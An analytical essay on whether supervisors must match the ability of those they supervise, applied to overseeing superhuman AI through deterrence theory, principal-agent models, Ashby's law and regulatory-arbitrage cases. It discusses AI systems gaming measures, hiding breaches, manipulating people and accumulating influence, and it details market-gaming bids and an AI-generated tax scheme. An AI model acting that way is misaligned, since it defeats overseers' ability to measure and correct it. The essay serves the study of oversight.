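In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that humans are *universal explainers*, able to understand anything that can be understood, so no other mind could be permanently beyond human understanding. He compares people with computers, since a laptop with enough time and memory can run any program that a supercomputer can. He thinks people have a similar universality because they can guess at new explanations, criticise them and improve the ones that survive. In his view, claiming that only a higher intelligence could understand some truths amounts to claiming that part of the world has no explanation. An AI system could still think faster and remember more than a person, but people could narrow those gaps by using computers.

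Deutsch's comparison with computers does not fully support his conclusion, because being able to run any program is not the same as being able to understand what it does. With enough paper and patience, a person could carry out every calculation a chess engine makes and reach the engine's move without any idea why it was good. Deutsch also needs the claim that human creativity has no upper limit. The long success of science is some evidence for this, but it cannot rule out a limit we have not yet reached.

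Chess is also some evidence against the view. If players differed only in speed, a club player with a week for each move should be able to compete with Carlsen playing at normal speed, which seems unlikely. Deutsch could reply that the club player lacks knowledge of chess, and that anyone with enough interest and time can acquire it.

If Deutsch is right, no capability gap is radical in principle. Any scheme a superhuman system devised would have an explanation that a human judge could eventually follow, and checks would fail only because people ran out of time, memory or staff. Regulators could then protect themselves by slowing things down. For instance, they could refuse to license a financial product until their own staff understood it, which would also give its maker a reason to explain it clearly.

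But human understanding might come too late. If a system thought a million times faster than a person and spent one day devising a tax scheme, an investigator would need more than 2,700 years to retrace all of its thinking. Following a finished explanation, such as a mathematical proof, is usually much quicker than finding it. The investigator might therefore need only a few weeks to understand an honest account of the scheme, but a system with something to hide would have no reason to give one.

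## Supervising someone cleverer

The argument from parity assumes that people can restrain someone only if they are nearly as able as that person. Two economic theories bear on this assumption, though neither was designed to test it. One is about how penalties deter lawbreakers, and the other is about how people can delegate work to someone who knows more than they do.

### Deterrence when detection is poor

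Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, trace the theory of deterrence to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and its revival to the economist Gary Becker in 1968. Let g be what an offender gains by breaking a rule, F the penalty, and p the chance of having to pay it, counting every step from detection to enforcement. An offender who cares only about the average result will obey if

p × F ≥ g.

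Suppose a company would gain €10 million from a breach that carries a fine of €50 million. The breach is profitable on average if the chance of paying the fine is below 20%. At 30% the expected fine is €15 million, which is more than the gain, but at 10% it is only €5 million.

The offender's intelligence does not appear in the inequality. It matters only if it changes one of the three quantities, most obviously by making breaches harder to detect. Bentham already saw that the state can make up for poor detection with a larger fine. For a gain of €10 million, the smallest fines that deter are these:

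| Chance of paying | Smallest fine that deters |
|---|---|
| 30% | €33 million |
| 10% | €100 million |
| 1% | €1 billion |
| 0.1% | €10 billion |

But a fine cannot take more than the offender has. If the company is worth €200 million, no fine will deter it once the chance of paying falls below 5%. Prison raises the limit for human offenders, who can lose their freedom as well as their money. Becker argued that the state should set fines at the maximum, because a high fine with few inspectors deters as well as a low fine with many, and costs less. A state that followed this advice could not raise its fines any further to deter a cleverer offender.

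Mistakes in court weaken deterrence further. Let a be the chance that a court acquits a guilty defendant, and b the chance that it convicts an innocent one. If investigators are equally likely to bring either to court, the condition becomes

p × (1 − a − b) × F ≥ g.

Wrongful convictions weaken deterrence because they shrink the reward for obeying. In the example with 30% detection, error rates of 25% and 10% cut the effective penalty from €15 million to €9.75 million, and the breach becomes profitable again. If the judges cannot tell guilty from innocent at all, they convict both at the same rate, so a + b = 1, the left-hand side is zero, and no fine deters, however large it is and however much the offender owns.

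That is a precise version of what Rost calls a radical gap, in which checkers can no longer judge conduct independently. It would also let researchers test for the gap without waiting for a check to fail, by giving judges cases whose correct answers are already known and counting the errors.

Checkers can sometimes do their job with less understanding. Polinsky and Shavell note that a regulator who punishes carelessness has to know what proper care would have been, whereas one who makes companies pay for all the harm they cause only has to measure the harm. An official who cannot tell a safe chemical tank from a dangerous one can still fine the owner when it leaks. But fines for harm have to be much larger than fines for risky acts. Suppose a careless company runs a 1% risk of a €1 billion spill. If it were certain to be fined for the carelessness, a fine of €10 million would match the expected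 harm. A fine imposed only after a spill would have to be €1 billion, which a company worth €200 million could not pay.

### Offenders who hide

Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, criticises the standard theory for neglecting what offenders do to avoid being caught. A higher penalty makes a breach less attractive but hiding it more worthwhile. Suppose $5,000 spent on coaching a witness cuts the chance of a $100,000 penalty by ten percentage points. The coaching is worth buying because it saves $10,000 on average. If the penalty rises to $1 million, the same coaching saves $100,000. Larger penalties can therefore lower the chance of punishment, presumably most for offenders who are good at hiding. Langlais, in *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence*, shows that tougher enforcement can lead to fewer arrests while offenders commit more crimes, so a regulator cannot treat a fall in cases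 as proof of success.

Sanchirico would rather make wrongdoing harder to hide than increase the punishment for hiding it, and shows how ordinary questioning already makes hiding harder. Witnesses must answer from memory, while the questioner may use notes and software that checks each answer against earlier ones. Witnesses do not see the questions in advance, and the questioner can press wherever an answer sounds weak. Questioners can take turns as the witness tires. Anyone who helped with the cover-up may also testify in exchange for leniency.

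None of this requires a questioner as clever as the witness, so it is evidence against the simple claim that checks require parity. But the methods work because liars forget, get tired and need accomplices. They would do little against a liar who had a perfect memory, never tired and had no accomplices.

### The dispute over principals and agents

A *principal* delegates a task to an *agent*, who has interests of its own. In an example adapted from *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026), a mine owner hires a prospector. Searching hard takes effort that the prospector values at €30, and it raises the chance of finding gold from one third to two thirds. If the owner could watch the prospector work, they could pay €30 for a hard search. But the owner sees only whether there is gold, so they have to offer a bonus for finding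 it. Because searching hard raises the chance of earning the bonus by only one third, the bonus must be at least €90 to make up for the effort. The prospector then earns €60 on average for €30 of effort.

The extra €30 is an *agency rent*, the amount an agent gains beyond its necessary pay because the principal cannot see everything the agent knows and does. The rent would disappear if the owner could pay €60 for a find and charge the prospector €30 for a failure. As with fines, the problem is partly that one party can take only so much from the other.

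The dispute about AI began with a prediction by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He expected people to hand more and more decisions to AI systems that pursue easily measured goals, such as raising a company's profits or reducing the number of complaints about crime. As the systems improved, they would find ways to meet these goals without delivering what people wanted. For example, advisers might manipulate investors into believing they had done some good, and police systems might produce a false sense of security. Systems that sought influence for themselves would game whatever standard people used to catch them.

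Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that this did not fit what economists know about agents. Economists have found that agency problems get worse when more of the agent's actions are hidden, when results are noisier, or when agents can easily coordinate, but they have "not found that smarter agents are more problematic". The agents in their models are usually perfectly rational, and so as clever as an agent could be, yet they earn only modest rents. Hanson imagined a twelve-year-old heir choosing people to manage a fortune or a kingdom, and suspected that the child would do better with cleverer managers.

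Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI risk, answered with examples of real heirs in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*. Edward V of England was twelve when his protector, the future Richard III, deposed him and then probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, lost his throne to his chief administrator after 36 days. Armstrong thinks economists see modest rents because they study settings where strong institutions punish agents who go too far. Hanson's conclusion would hold for AI only if institutions or rivals could still punish AI agents that went too far.

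These examples show that an agent can take everything, but they don't show that cleverness was the reason. Advisers have also deposed plenty of adult rulers. A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that we should ask whether children lose their thrones more often than adults do, but nobody in the exchange had the figures.

Another commenter found a more serious weakness in Hanson's case. If a model assumes everyone is perfectly rational, its author cannot test what happens when one party is cleverer than another. The lack of findings that clever agents cause trouble may only mean that hardly anyone has looked.

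In 2020, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed what the principal-agent literature could say about AI risk. After a long search and conversations with specialists in contract theory, they found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. One of them, Zhao's *Moral Hazard With Unawareness* (2008), allows either party to overlook possible actions and be surprised after signing. More importantly, Carlier and Davidson noticed that in most models the principal knows every action open to the agent. The worry about a superhuman system is that it might do something nobody had thought of, and these models exclude that possibility.

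They did not think the literature refuted or supported Christiano. He told them he expected AI systems to earn ordinary-sized rents and save them up until the systems had more influence than people. The harm would come from how the systems later used that influence, which principal-agent models do not cover.

Carlier and Davidson were less worried than Armstrong about enforcement, because people who found they could not enforce agreements with AI systems would stop using them. This is true of breaches that people notice, but a system that hid its breaches well would look reliable, and people would probably give it more work.

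Hanson answered their main point by arguing that real agency relations are full of things the principal has never thought of, and that economists built their models to explain those relations. If leaving out such ignorance had made the models fail badly, somebody would have gained a reputation by adding it. So anyone who thinks the models are useless for AI must explain why people's ignorance about AI would be different in kind or far greater in scale. The demand is reasonable, but a defender of parity can answer it. The parity argument concerns a gap much wider than any that employers have faced, and the success of models fitted to human agents is little evidence that they would fit agents outside the human range.

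### Principals who don't know what is possible

Economists call this kind of ignorance *unawareness*. An employer who is uncertain whether an accountant is stealing can order an audit, but an unaware employer, who has never imagined that accounts could be falsified, has no reason to order one.

Most early models made the agent the unaware party. For example, *Incentives for Unaware Agents* (von Thadden and Zhao, 2012) asks when an employer should keep workers ignorant of some of their options. Since 2020, several economists have studied the opposite case, in which the principal is unaware.

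In one such model, from *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness* (Auster and Pavoni, 2024), the principal lists the actions the agent may take, but can list only those it knows about. Suppose a company's purchasing manager buys machines graded from 0 to 100. Only the manager can see what a job requires, but the manager always wants a machine 20 grades higher than headquarters would choose. If all jobs are equally likely and losses grow with the square of the mismatch, a fully informed headquarters would let the manager buy anything up to grade 60.

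If headquarters knows of no machines in the middle of the range, the manager does best by hiding only the machines between about grade 43 and grade 77. Headquarters then permits anything up to 43 and also the machine at 77, because demanding jobs would otherwise get very unsuitable equipment. By Auster and Pavoni's formulas, the concealment eliminates about two-thirds of what headquarters gained by setting a limit. The manager can hide less when headquarters knows more at the start.

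Auster and Pavoni also report a survey of about 1,400 Italian retail investors. Those who knew less about finance said that advisers had offered them fewer products, and more extreme ones. The model predicts this, but these investors may also differ from others in other ways that affect what advisers offer them.

*Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) considers a government that buys a complicated product, such as a new weapon, without knowing all the possible costs of making it. If the government has overlooked only high costs, contractors who face them will tell it, because otherwise its offers would be too low to accept. If it has overlooked only low costs, no contractor will mention them. A principal can thus expect an agent to reveal the gaps in the principal's knowledge that hurt the agent, but not those that let the agent overcharge.

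A principal can also encourage candour by promising not to use an adviser's information in ways that leave the adviser worse off. In an example by Piermont (2023), in *Iterated Revelation*, an investor who has never considered exchange rates picks an investment worth 3 to the investor and 2 to the broker. If the broker explained exchange rates, the investor would choose a plan worth 5 and 1, so the broker says nothing. If the investor first promises to keep the original plan unless the broker agrees to a change, the broker can safely explain, and they can move to a plan worth 4 and 3. Piermont proves that any arrangement guaranteeing full disclosure must be equivalent to a series of such promises. Full disclosure is therefore not guaranteed where the principal cannot make them credibly. Piermont doubts, for instance, that a politician drafting a law could credibly give a scientific adviser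 a veto.

These papers make Carlier and Davidson's count of two out of date. They also cast doubt on Carlier and Davidson's view that such models would teach little because the conclusions follow too directly from the assumptions. It was not obvious beforehand that the purchasing manager would hide the middle of the range, or that the broker's veto would help the investor.

But the principals in these models lack only information, and they understand an option perfectly as soon as the agent reveals it. A person from the eleventh century would not understand an air conditioner from a sketch, and checkers facing a superhuman system might often be in the same position. Rauba and colleagues apply the theory to AI models that supervise other AI models, but they rely on hidden information and hidden actions and also leave out this problem.

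### A contract that needs no foresight

The economist Gabriel Carroll asked what a principal can guarantee without knowing all the agent's options. In his article *Robust Incentives for Effort*, an owner knows that a worker can produce €90 of output on average at a personal cost of €10, but the worker may also have methods the owner could never imagine. The owner offers the worker a third of whatever the worker produces.

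With the known method, the worker would earn €30 and be €20 better off after the cost of the effort. So the worker will choose an unknown method only if it leaves them at least €20 better off, which means being paid at least €20. The owner keeps twice what the worker gets, so the owner receives at least €40, whatever the worker does. For a single known method with average output Y and cost c, the best guarantee of this kind is

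(√Y − √c)²,

which here is also €40. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, proves that when the principal judges contracts by their worst case, no contract can beat the best simple share of output.

This result is strong evidence against the assumption that checkers must be about as able as the people they check. The owner's guarantee would be the same if the worker were a genius, because the owner never has to understand the worker's methods.

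The owner can still lose money by guessing wrong. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, explains the theorem by saying that any unknown action that benefits the agent also benefits the principal, but this is slightly too strong. The known method would give the owner €60. If the worker discovers how to produce €63 with no effort, the worker gains €1 and the owner gets only €42. The survey also reports that the shortfall from the best contract for a fully informed principal can grow in proportion to the number of possible actions.

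Experience may not help the principal either. *Robust Contracts with Exploration* (2022) studies a principal who hires repeatedly and can learn from the results. It finds that, under some conditions, the principal gets the best guarantee by offering Carroll's original contract every time.

The guarantee also depends on three assumptions that a clever agent might violate: the owner can measure the output accurately, the output is never worth less than nothing, and both sides keep to the contract. A worker who faked the measurements could collect a third of €90 while producing nothing. One who poisoned a river could do damage that the measured output didn't include. Carroll's theorem therefore assumes that the worker won't game the measures, which was Christiano's main worry.

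### Ashby's law of requisite variety

A law formulated by the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby can serve as a more general argument for parity. It applies to any regulator, meaning anything meant to keep a result steady despite disturbances, such as a thermostat in changing weather. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* explains that a regulator that responds in the same way to two different disturbances will get two different results. To block every disturbance, it therefore needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances.

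Suppose a company can try any of 64 schemes and a regulator has eight possible responses. If no response produces the same outcome against two different schemes, there must be at least 64 ÷ 8 = 8 possible outcomes. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R).

V(E) is the variety of outcomes, V(D) the variety of disturbances and V(R) the variety of the regulator's responses. With base-2 logarithms, the example gives 6 − 3 = 3, which corresponds to 2³ = 8 outcomes. If a superhuman system could devise a million schemes and its regulator had only a thousand responses, at least a thousand outcomes would remain possible, and the public would probably dislike some of them.

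The arithmetic is correct, but it counts options and does not measure intelligence. A slow-witted regulator with a long enough book of instructions would satisfy the law. To regulate well, though, it must also know which response to use. *Law of Requisite Variety*, a dictionary entry on the same site, so gives a second reading, in which the available information limits how well a regulator can choose.

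The assumption that one response can never deal with two schemes is often false. For example, a bank that refuses every loan without collateral protects its money from many different confidence tricks with that one rule.

A regulator can also reduce the disturbances instead of matching them. The fuller version of Ashby's law subtracts a further term, K, for *buffering*, which is anything that absorbs disturbances before the regulator has to act, as thick walls do for a thermostat. The regulator might also permit only eight of the company's 64 schemes, so that its eight responses are enough to hold the outcome steady.

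Auster and Pavoni's work explains why it matters that the regulator lists what is permitted. If the principal knows every possible action, forbidding 56 schemes is the same as permitting the other eight. But if the principal is unaware of some actions, a list of forbidden actions leaves those open, and the agent has no reason to mention them. A list of permitted actions excludes them automatically.

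A list of permitted activities also rules out useful schemes the regulator has never heard of. And it restricts a company only if someone notices when the company does something else, which is hard when a bank can redesign a forbidden loan to look like a permitted sale.

### Where intelligence matters

We can test whether intelligence alone defeats a supervisor by changing nothing else. If the prospector becomes a thousand times cleverer but can still only search hard or idle, and the owner can still see any gold and pay the bonus, the €90 bonus works exactly as before. But if a prospector of ordinary intelligence can walk off with the gold in a country with no courts, the owner may lose everything.

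Hanson's claim about clever agents therefore holds in theory, but only where the principal can enforce the agreement and trust the measurements. Lacking either is a bigger problem than not knowing all of the agent's options. That ignorance costs principals money in all the models where the agent hides options, but Carroll's contract limits the loss as long as output is measured accurately and the principal cares about nothing else.

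Greater intelligence is likely to bring all these problems together, because a clever party is better at finding actions that nobody has listed, falsifying measurements and putting its assets beyond a court's reach. Still, the premise that checkers need ability close to the checked party's is too broad. They need to measure the results they care about and enforce penalties, which may take much less ability than following everything the other party does. If so, checks on clever parties should work best where bad results are obvious and hard to disguise, and worst where they depend on somebody having foreseen the trick and banned it.

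## Regulatory arbitrage as evidence

Checks that depend on somebody foreseeing a trick should do worst against *regulatory arbitrage*, arranging a transaction to escape a rule while keeping the economic substance the rule targets. A bank that may not lend to a property company might instead buy its office block and agree to sell it back a year later for 8% more. The company gets cash now and repays it with interest, but on paper nobody has lent anything. Firms often don't need to hide such deals, because the deals may break no rule. Regulators can therefore study them afterwards, and the regulators' records give some idea of whether firms stay ahead of them by being cleverer or in some other way.

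### The regulatory dialectic

The economist Edward Kane (2012), in *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking*, describes this contest as a *regulatory dialectic*, borrowing Hegel's pattern of thesis, antithesis and synthesis. Regulators make a rule, firms find ways round it, and regulators make a new rule, which firms again try to get round. Kane argues that the process never settles, because firms avoid rules quickly and inventively while regulators are usually slow to replace them.

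Kane (1981), in *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, had already suggested that American banks moved faster than their regulators because bank managers adapted to change more efficiently, on average, than agency managers. In his account, as markets and technology changed faster in the 1960s and 1970s, banks responded sooner and agencies later, until innovation could overwhelm traditional regulation. Kane offered this as a hypothesis to explain the period and did not measure it. He also left open why bankers adapted better. They might have been cleverer, but they also had a stronger incentive, since a banker can keep the profit from a loophole, while an official who closes it gets no share of what the public saves.

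A loophole can survive even when everybody understands it. The US government insures bank deposits up to a limit, which was $250,000 per customer at each bank when Kane wrote in 2012. A service called CDARS split large deposits among many banks so that each piece stayed under the limit, which let one customer insure as much as $50 million. Its founders included a former head of the federal agency that supervises national banks, and more than 3,000 institutions had joined. If this was a failure of regulation, it had little to do with anyone's intelligence. Kane complains that authorities are reluctant to undo an innovation once it is in wide use.

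### JPMorgan's electricity bids

FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes one of the best-documented rounds of the contest. FERC, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, regulates wholesale electricity markets in the United States. The order settled FERC's case against a JPMorgan subsidiary, which admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules.

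When JPMorgan bought the failing investment bank Bear Stearns in 2008, it acquired the right to sell the output of several gas-fired power plants in southern California. The plants dated from the 1950s and 1960s, and generating a megawatt-hour of electricity there often cost more than the $30 to $35 it usually sold for. JPMorgan still owed about $170 million a year in rent for them. In 2010 it rented two more plants, partly to learn how the market worked, and lost money on them for eight months.

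The company that ran the Californian market held one auction the day before delivery and another on the day itself, and its software chose among the offers. If the market price turned out to be less than a chosen plant had asked for, the market operator topped up the plant's revenue. These top-ups, called *make-whole payments*, were meant to protect plants that had bid in good faith. In September 2010 JPMorgan's traders found a way to live off them:

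1. They asked the highest permitted price for the plant's minimum output. The rules let a plant charge up to twice its estimated costs for running at its lowest level, which for one plant came to about $90 for each of the first 91 megawatt-hours.
2. They asked less than nothing for the rest, offering to pay the operator $30 for every further megawatt-hour it took. Averaged over the plant's full output of about 225 megawatt-hours, the whole offer came to roughly $19, well below the market price. The software accepted it.
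3. On the day of delivery, they offered to buy back everything above the minimum for slightly more than the market price. The plant then often ran at its lowest level.
4. They collected the full $90 for the minimum output. Because of a quirk in the payment formula, they also kept market revenue for the same electricity.

On 22 September 2010, one plant earned $71,962 in the market and spent $106,567 on gas and other running costs, a loss of $34,605. Make-whole payments of $159,987 turned the loss into a profit of $125,382. Over six months, the two rented plants lost $7.6 million at market prices and received $34.6 million in make-whole payments. The traders' unit sent managers an optimistic projection of $1.5 to $2 billion in profits by 2018 if the bids kept working at each of the Californian plants.

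By March 2011, the operator's market monitors, who look for abuse, were asking JPMorgan about its bids. That same month, the operator described the trick to FERC when it applied for a rule change, which FERC approved.

In April the traders started using another flaw. They offered electricity for the last hours of one day at minus $30 per megawatt-hour, and the next day asked $999 for the hours between midnight and 2 a.m. The software processed one day at a time, so it had already accepted the first offer when the second arrived. Because a power plant cannot stop instantly, the software also bought the electricity it produced while slowing down. The operator paid $999 per megawatt-hour for that electricity when the market price was about $12.

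Some attempts failed. JPMorgan also had a plant in Michigan that sold into the Midwestern market. The traders waited until that market's operator had committed to run the plant for the last four hours of a day, then raised the plant's declared minimum running time from four hours to 20. They would have received about $2.5 million for electricity that took $123,000 of gas to produce, but a member of the operator's staff overrode the software. Another experiment in the same market lost $139,000 in a day because the software blocked the make-whole payments.

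FERC's enforcement staff counted twelve strategies, ten of which JPMorgan began while the staff were investigating it. The two market operators asked for five urgent rule changes because of JPMorgan's bids. FERC approved all five and backdated them to the day of the request or another early date, so that nobody could keep exploiting the old rules while it deliberated. In July 2013, JPMorgan agreed to pay $410 million, including a $285 million penalty and $125 million in alleged profits.

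The traders stayed ahead of the rule-writers for much of two years, but they do not seem to have been far cleverer. FERC's staff concluded that the traders could usually predict what the software would do because they had tested their bids and read the results that the operators sent every day, which takes expertise and patience more than brilliance. The checkers understood the first strategy well enough to stop it about six months after it began. They could also see that the bids made no sense as ordinary business, because the bids lost money at market prices. The checkers lacked foresight and speed, but they could judge the conduct for themselves once they had the bids and the accounts.

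The settlement may not have been large enough to deter others. A firm that expects to gain $125 million and to pay $410 million if caught will lose money on average only if its chance of being caught is above about 30%.

Cases like this are also a biased sample. If regulators had failed to understand a scheme, there would have been no settlement, so the schemes they have explained don't show how many others they failed to understand.

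### Bank capital under the Basel rules

Bank supervisors from many countries meet in Basel, Switzerland, to agree how much *capital* banks must have. Capital is the shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. The first agreement, Basel I (1988), required capital in proportion to a bank's *risk-weighted assets*, a total in which safer kinds of asset count for less. But the categories were crude, so two business loans could have the same weight even if one was much more likely to default.

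Suppose a bank must have capital equal to at least 8% of its business loans. It has only €6 million of capital for €100 million of loans, half of them safe and half risky. It could raise another €2 million from its shareholders, or it could sell €25 million of the safe loans and use the money to pay off debt. Selling the loans would leave it with €6 million of capital for €75 million of loans, which meets the 8% requirement. But it would have no more capital than before to cover losses on its risky loans, which would now make up two-thirds of the total.

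Kane says managers found this sort of sale temptingly easy. Banks also packaged loans into securities and, in his view, persuaded credit-rating agencies to rate them too highly. Kane (2011), in *Loose Ends in Capital Regulation*, adds that avoidance began immediately, whereas Basel II and Basel III came after a long delay. Supervisors did not agree on Basel II until 2004, and it tied some of the weights to credit ratings, which gave banks another reason to want high ratings.

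Most banks kept reporting capital far above the minimum even during the financial crisis that began in 2007. Kane cites research finding that risk-weighted capital did not help predict which banks would need rescuing. This failure was much larger than the one in the electricity markets, because the rule had stopped measuring what supervisors wanted to know about a whole industry.

Kane is a fierce critic of bank bailouts and is making an argument more than testing one, but he doesn't mainly blame the bankers' superior intelligence. He thinks that regulators did not seem very worried about the loopholes, and that some of the loopholes were political. European Union law, for instance, gave government debt a risk weight of zero, so a bank could hold Greek government bonds in euros without any capital against them and without having to outwit anyone.

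### Are bankers cleverer than their regulators?

Schwarcz (2014), in *The Impact of Income Disparity on Financial Regulation*, argues that a gap in ability weakens financial regulation. Financial firms pay about twice as much as regulators do for comparable work, and the difference is larger at the top. Schwarcz infers that agencies cannot compete for the ablest people and therefore have trouble processing information as well as obtaining it. But he measures pay and only infers the difference in ability. He also concedes that rating agencies and the most sophisticated investors missed or underrated early warnings of the financial crisis, even though they could afford to hire whomever they liked.

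Bond and Glode (2014), in *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators*, offer a theory of how such a gap could arise even if regulators had plenty of money. They assume that people will accept lower pay to work in regulation because they get some personal benefit from it, such as the sense of doing something useful. Suppose a strong candidate could earn €100,000 at a bank or complete ten investigations a year as a regulator, while a weaker candidate could earn €50,000 or complete five. If each would take a €20,000 pay cut to work in regulation, an agency can hire the strong candidate for €80,000, or €8,000 per investigation, or the weaker one for €30,000, or €6,000 per investigation. An agency that wants the most investigations for its money will hire the weaker candidate.

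In Bond and Glode's model, the skill gap between bankers and regulators widens in a boom, when banks hire away the best regulators and misbehaviour increases. Bond and Glode started from the common belief that regulators are less skilled than bankers and offered an explanation for it, but they did not set out to test it.

High pay also does not prove high ability. *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry* (Philippon and Reshef, 2012) traces pay from 1909 to 2006. Until 1990 people in finance earned about as much as other workers with the same education. By 2006 they earned 50% more on average, and top executives earned 250% more. Bond and Glode cite the paper to support the observation that regulators' pay is comparatively low and depends less on performance.

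If finance firms had been raising pay to attract talent, their staff should have become more talented relative to other workers. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2022) tested this in *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, using records of Swedish workers from 1990 to 2017. They measured talent by men's military aptitude tests and women's school grades, most of which dated from before the person chose a career. People in finance were more talented than average throughout, but their lead did not grow, either on average or among the most talented. Talent and education together explained at most 20% of the rise in relative pay. Up to half of the rise came from firms sharing their growing profits with staff, and even secretaries and doorkeepers in finance gained.

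Earning twice as much as a regulator doesn't show that a banker is much cleverer. But the Swedish study compares finance with the rest of the economy, not with regulators, so it doesn't rule out that regulators became less able while bankers stayed the same, or that regulators were less able all along.

### Advantages other than talent

Firms would find loopholes even if every regulator were as clever as every banker. Suppose a rulebook contains 200 rules, and careful drafting leaves each with only a 1% chance of a profitable flaw. The chance of at least one flaw is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The regulator has to get every rule right because a firm needs only one flaw to exploit, and many firms may be looking.

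Firms also have political influence. Kane argues that lobbyists often put loopholes into a rule while legislators and officials are still writing it. Such loopholes do not show that a firm later out-thought its regulator. Schwarcz points out that enforcement depends as much on the size of an agency's staff as on their skill.

Singapore offers a rough test because it pays its financial regulators as much as comparable private-sector workers or more. The International Monetary Fund believes that this helped it become a successful financial centre. But Schwarcz warns that Singapore's success may have causes specific to the country, and a successful financial centre might still have plenty of arbitrage.

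Speed was probably the biggest advantage in the electricity case. JPMorgan could change its bids every day, but a market operator had to ask FERC to change a rule. Suppose a firm finds λ loopholes a year, and each stays open for T years before somebody closes it. The average number open at any time is

N = λ × T.

A firm that finds four loopholes a year, each lasting six months, has two open on average. A party that found 400 a year would have 200 open, unless regulators also closed them faster. FERC's backdated rule changes shortened the time loopholes lasted without making anyone more capable. But greater ability would probably increase the rate at which a party finds loopholes, and regulators can shorten how long they last only so far, because somebody has to notice and understand a loophole before closing it.

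This evidence from arbitrage shows that regulators who can understand every trick can still fall behind if the tricks come too quickly. It does not show that firms usually escape rules by being cleverer than regulators.

### Rules about purpose

Lawmakers can also prohibit conduct according to its purpose, so that they don't have to close loopholes one at a time. After the energy company Enron gamed the Californian market, Congress gave FERC the power in 2005 to punish manipulation of any kind. The offers in JPMorgan's first strategy were all within the permitted price limits, but FERC's staff still concluded that they were manipulative, because the traders had designed them to trigger payments meant for somebody else. FERC explains that "no list of prohibited activities could be all-inclusive", and an agency restricted to such a list could not punish tricks it had failed to anticipate.

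Tax law has older versions of the same idea. Under the doctrine of substance over form, courts decide how to tax a transaction by what it does, whatever the parties call it. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), a taxpayer created a company, used it to pass shares to herself at a lower tax rate, and dissolved it within a week. Her lawyers followed the wording of the law on company reorganisations. The US Supreme Court ruled against her anyway, because the new company had no business purpose and the reorganisation was a sham.

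Some countries have also passed *general anti-abuse rules*, which let the authorities cancel the tax benefit of an abusive arrangement even if it complies with every specific provision. Britain's 2013 rule covers arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action.

Kane compares firms to children who obey the words of a parent's rule while defeating its purpose. Parents can punish this as disobedience, but officials find that harder because firms can appeal and help elect a friendlier government. Anti-abuse rules give officials some of the same freedom to punish such conduct.

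Tests of a deal's purpose also make differences in ability matter less. Finding a gap in thousands of pages of tax law may take a brilliant lawyer, but a judge of ordinary ability can ask whether anyone would have done the deal without the tax saving. If the answer is no, the judge doesn't have to match the lawyer's command of the text. This is further evidence against the premise that checkers need nearly as much ability as the party they check.

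But purpose can be hard to establish. FERC had a company presentation about a new strategy that "capture[d]" the make-whole payments, and it could also point out that the bids lost money at market prices. A cleverer party might leave no such documents and choose only schemes that also make an ordinary profit. Suppose a company moves its research laboratory to a country with excellent universities and very low taxes. A judge would have to decide which mattered more, and the company might argue convincingly that it moved for the universities.

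Vague rules also harm honest people, who cannot always predict how a court will judge their plans. If courts wrongly punish more of them, deterrence weakens, as in Polinsky and Shavell's formula.

### AI as a loophole-finder

An AI system does not need to exceed humans at everything to upset this balance. Reading tax law faster and finding more flaws in it might be enough. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, tested how well large language models could find such flaws. They wrote up 36 known schemes for reducing American taxes, and each write-up took at least nine hours of an expert's time. Twenty-one of the schemes depended on clever use of the law's wording, and the others shifted income between taxpayers or delayed the tax.

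In one test, the researchers replaced a step in each scheme with one that made it fail, then asked AI models whether the altered scheme was at least arguable. An expert would have rejected all 36. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12, Google's Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and Anthropic's Claude 4 accepted 20. When the researchers instead removed a step and asked for a replacement, the best models gave the right answer slightly more than half the time.

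The researchers also gave two slightly older models the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, and asked for a complete scheme. An expert gave full marks to 11 of 36 schemes from OpenAI's o1-preview and 7 of 36 from Claude 3.5. One of o1-preview's schemes appeared to be new.

The new scheme uses an investment fund that several people share and two bets whose results must be equal and opposite. Suppose the taxpayer owns 90% of the fund, and one bet loses €100,000 while the other gains €100,000. The fund first closes the losing bet, which gives the taxpayer a tax loss of €90,000. The other investors then put in enough money to reduce the taxpayer's share to 10%. When the fund closes the winning bet later the same year, the taxpayer has to report only €10,000 of the gain. The taxpayer can then deduct €80,000 from other income, although the two bets together lost nothing. The other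 investors report a matching €80,000 of extra gains, so the scheme would work best if they pay little or no tax.

A later article, *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025), says that this scheme would probably lose in court. Taxpayers who used it would also probably have to report it to the tax authorities. The researchers could not trace the model's scheme to any earlier source, but the existing safeguards would probably have been enough.

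Schemes that would lose in court can still be a problem. In the United States, a taxpayer who discloses a scheme and has a reasonable legal basis for it may avoid penalties even if a court later rejects it. If the taxpayer then owes only the tax saved, the payment F equals the gain g, and the deterrence condition p × F ≥ g holds only if the authorities are certain to challenge the scheme. A model that produced thousands of arguable schemes could make a challenge to any one of them much less likely, because officials would have to examine each one. Tax authorities could also use such models to find loopholes first. Blair-Stanek and colleagues have given all 36 schemes to researchers at the US tax authority and have withheld 31 from the public.

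*Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) describes a more disruptive kind of flaw. The name comes from computer security, where a zero-day is a weakness still unknown to the software's makers. A legal zero-day is an undiscovered flaw in the law that would cause serious disruption as soon as somebody pointed it out, without a court case, and would take weeks or months to repair.

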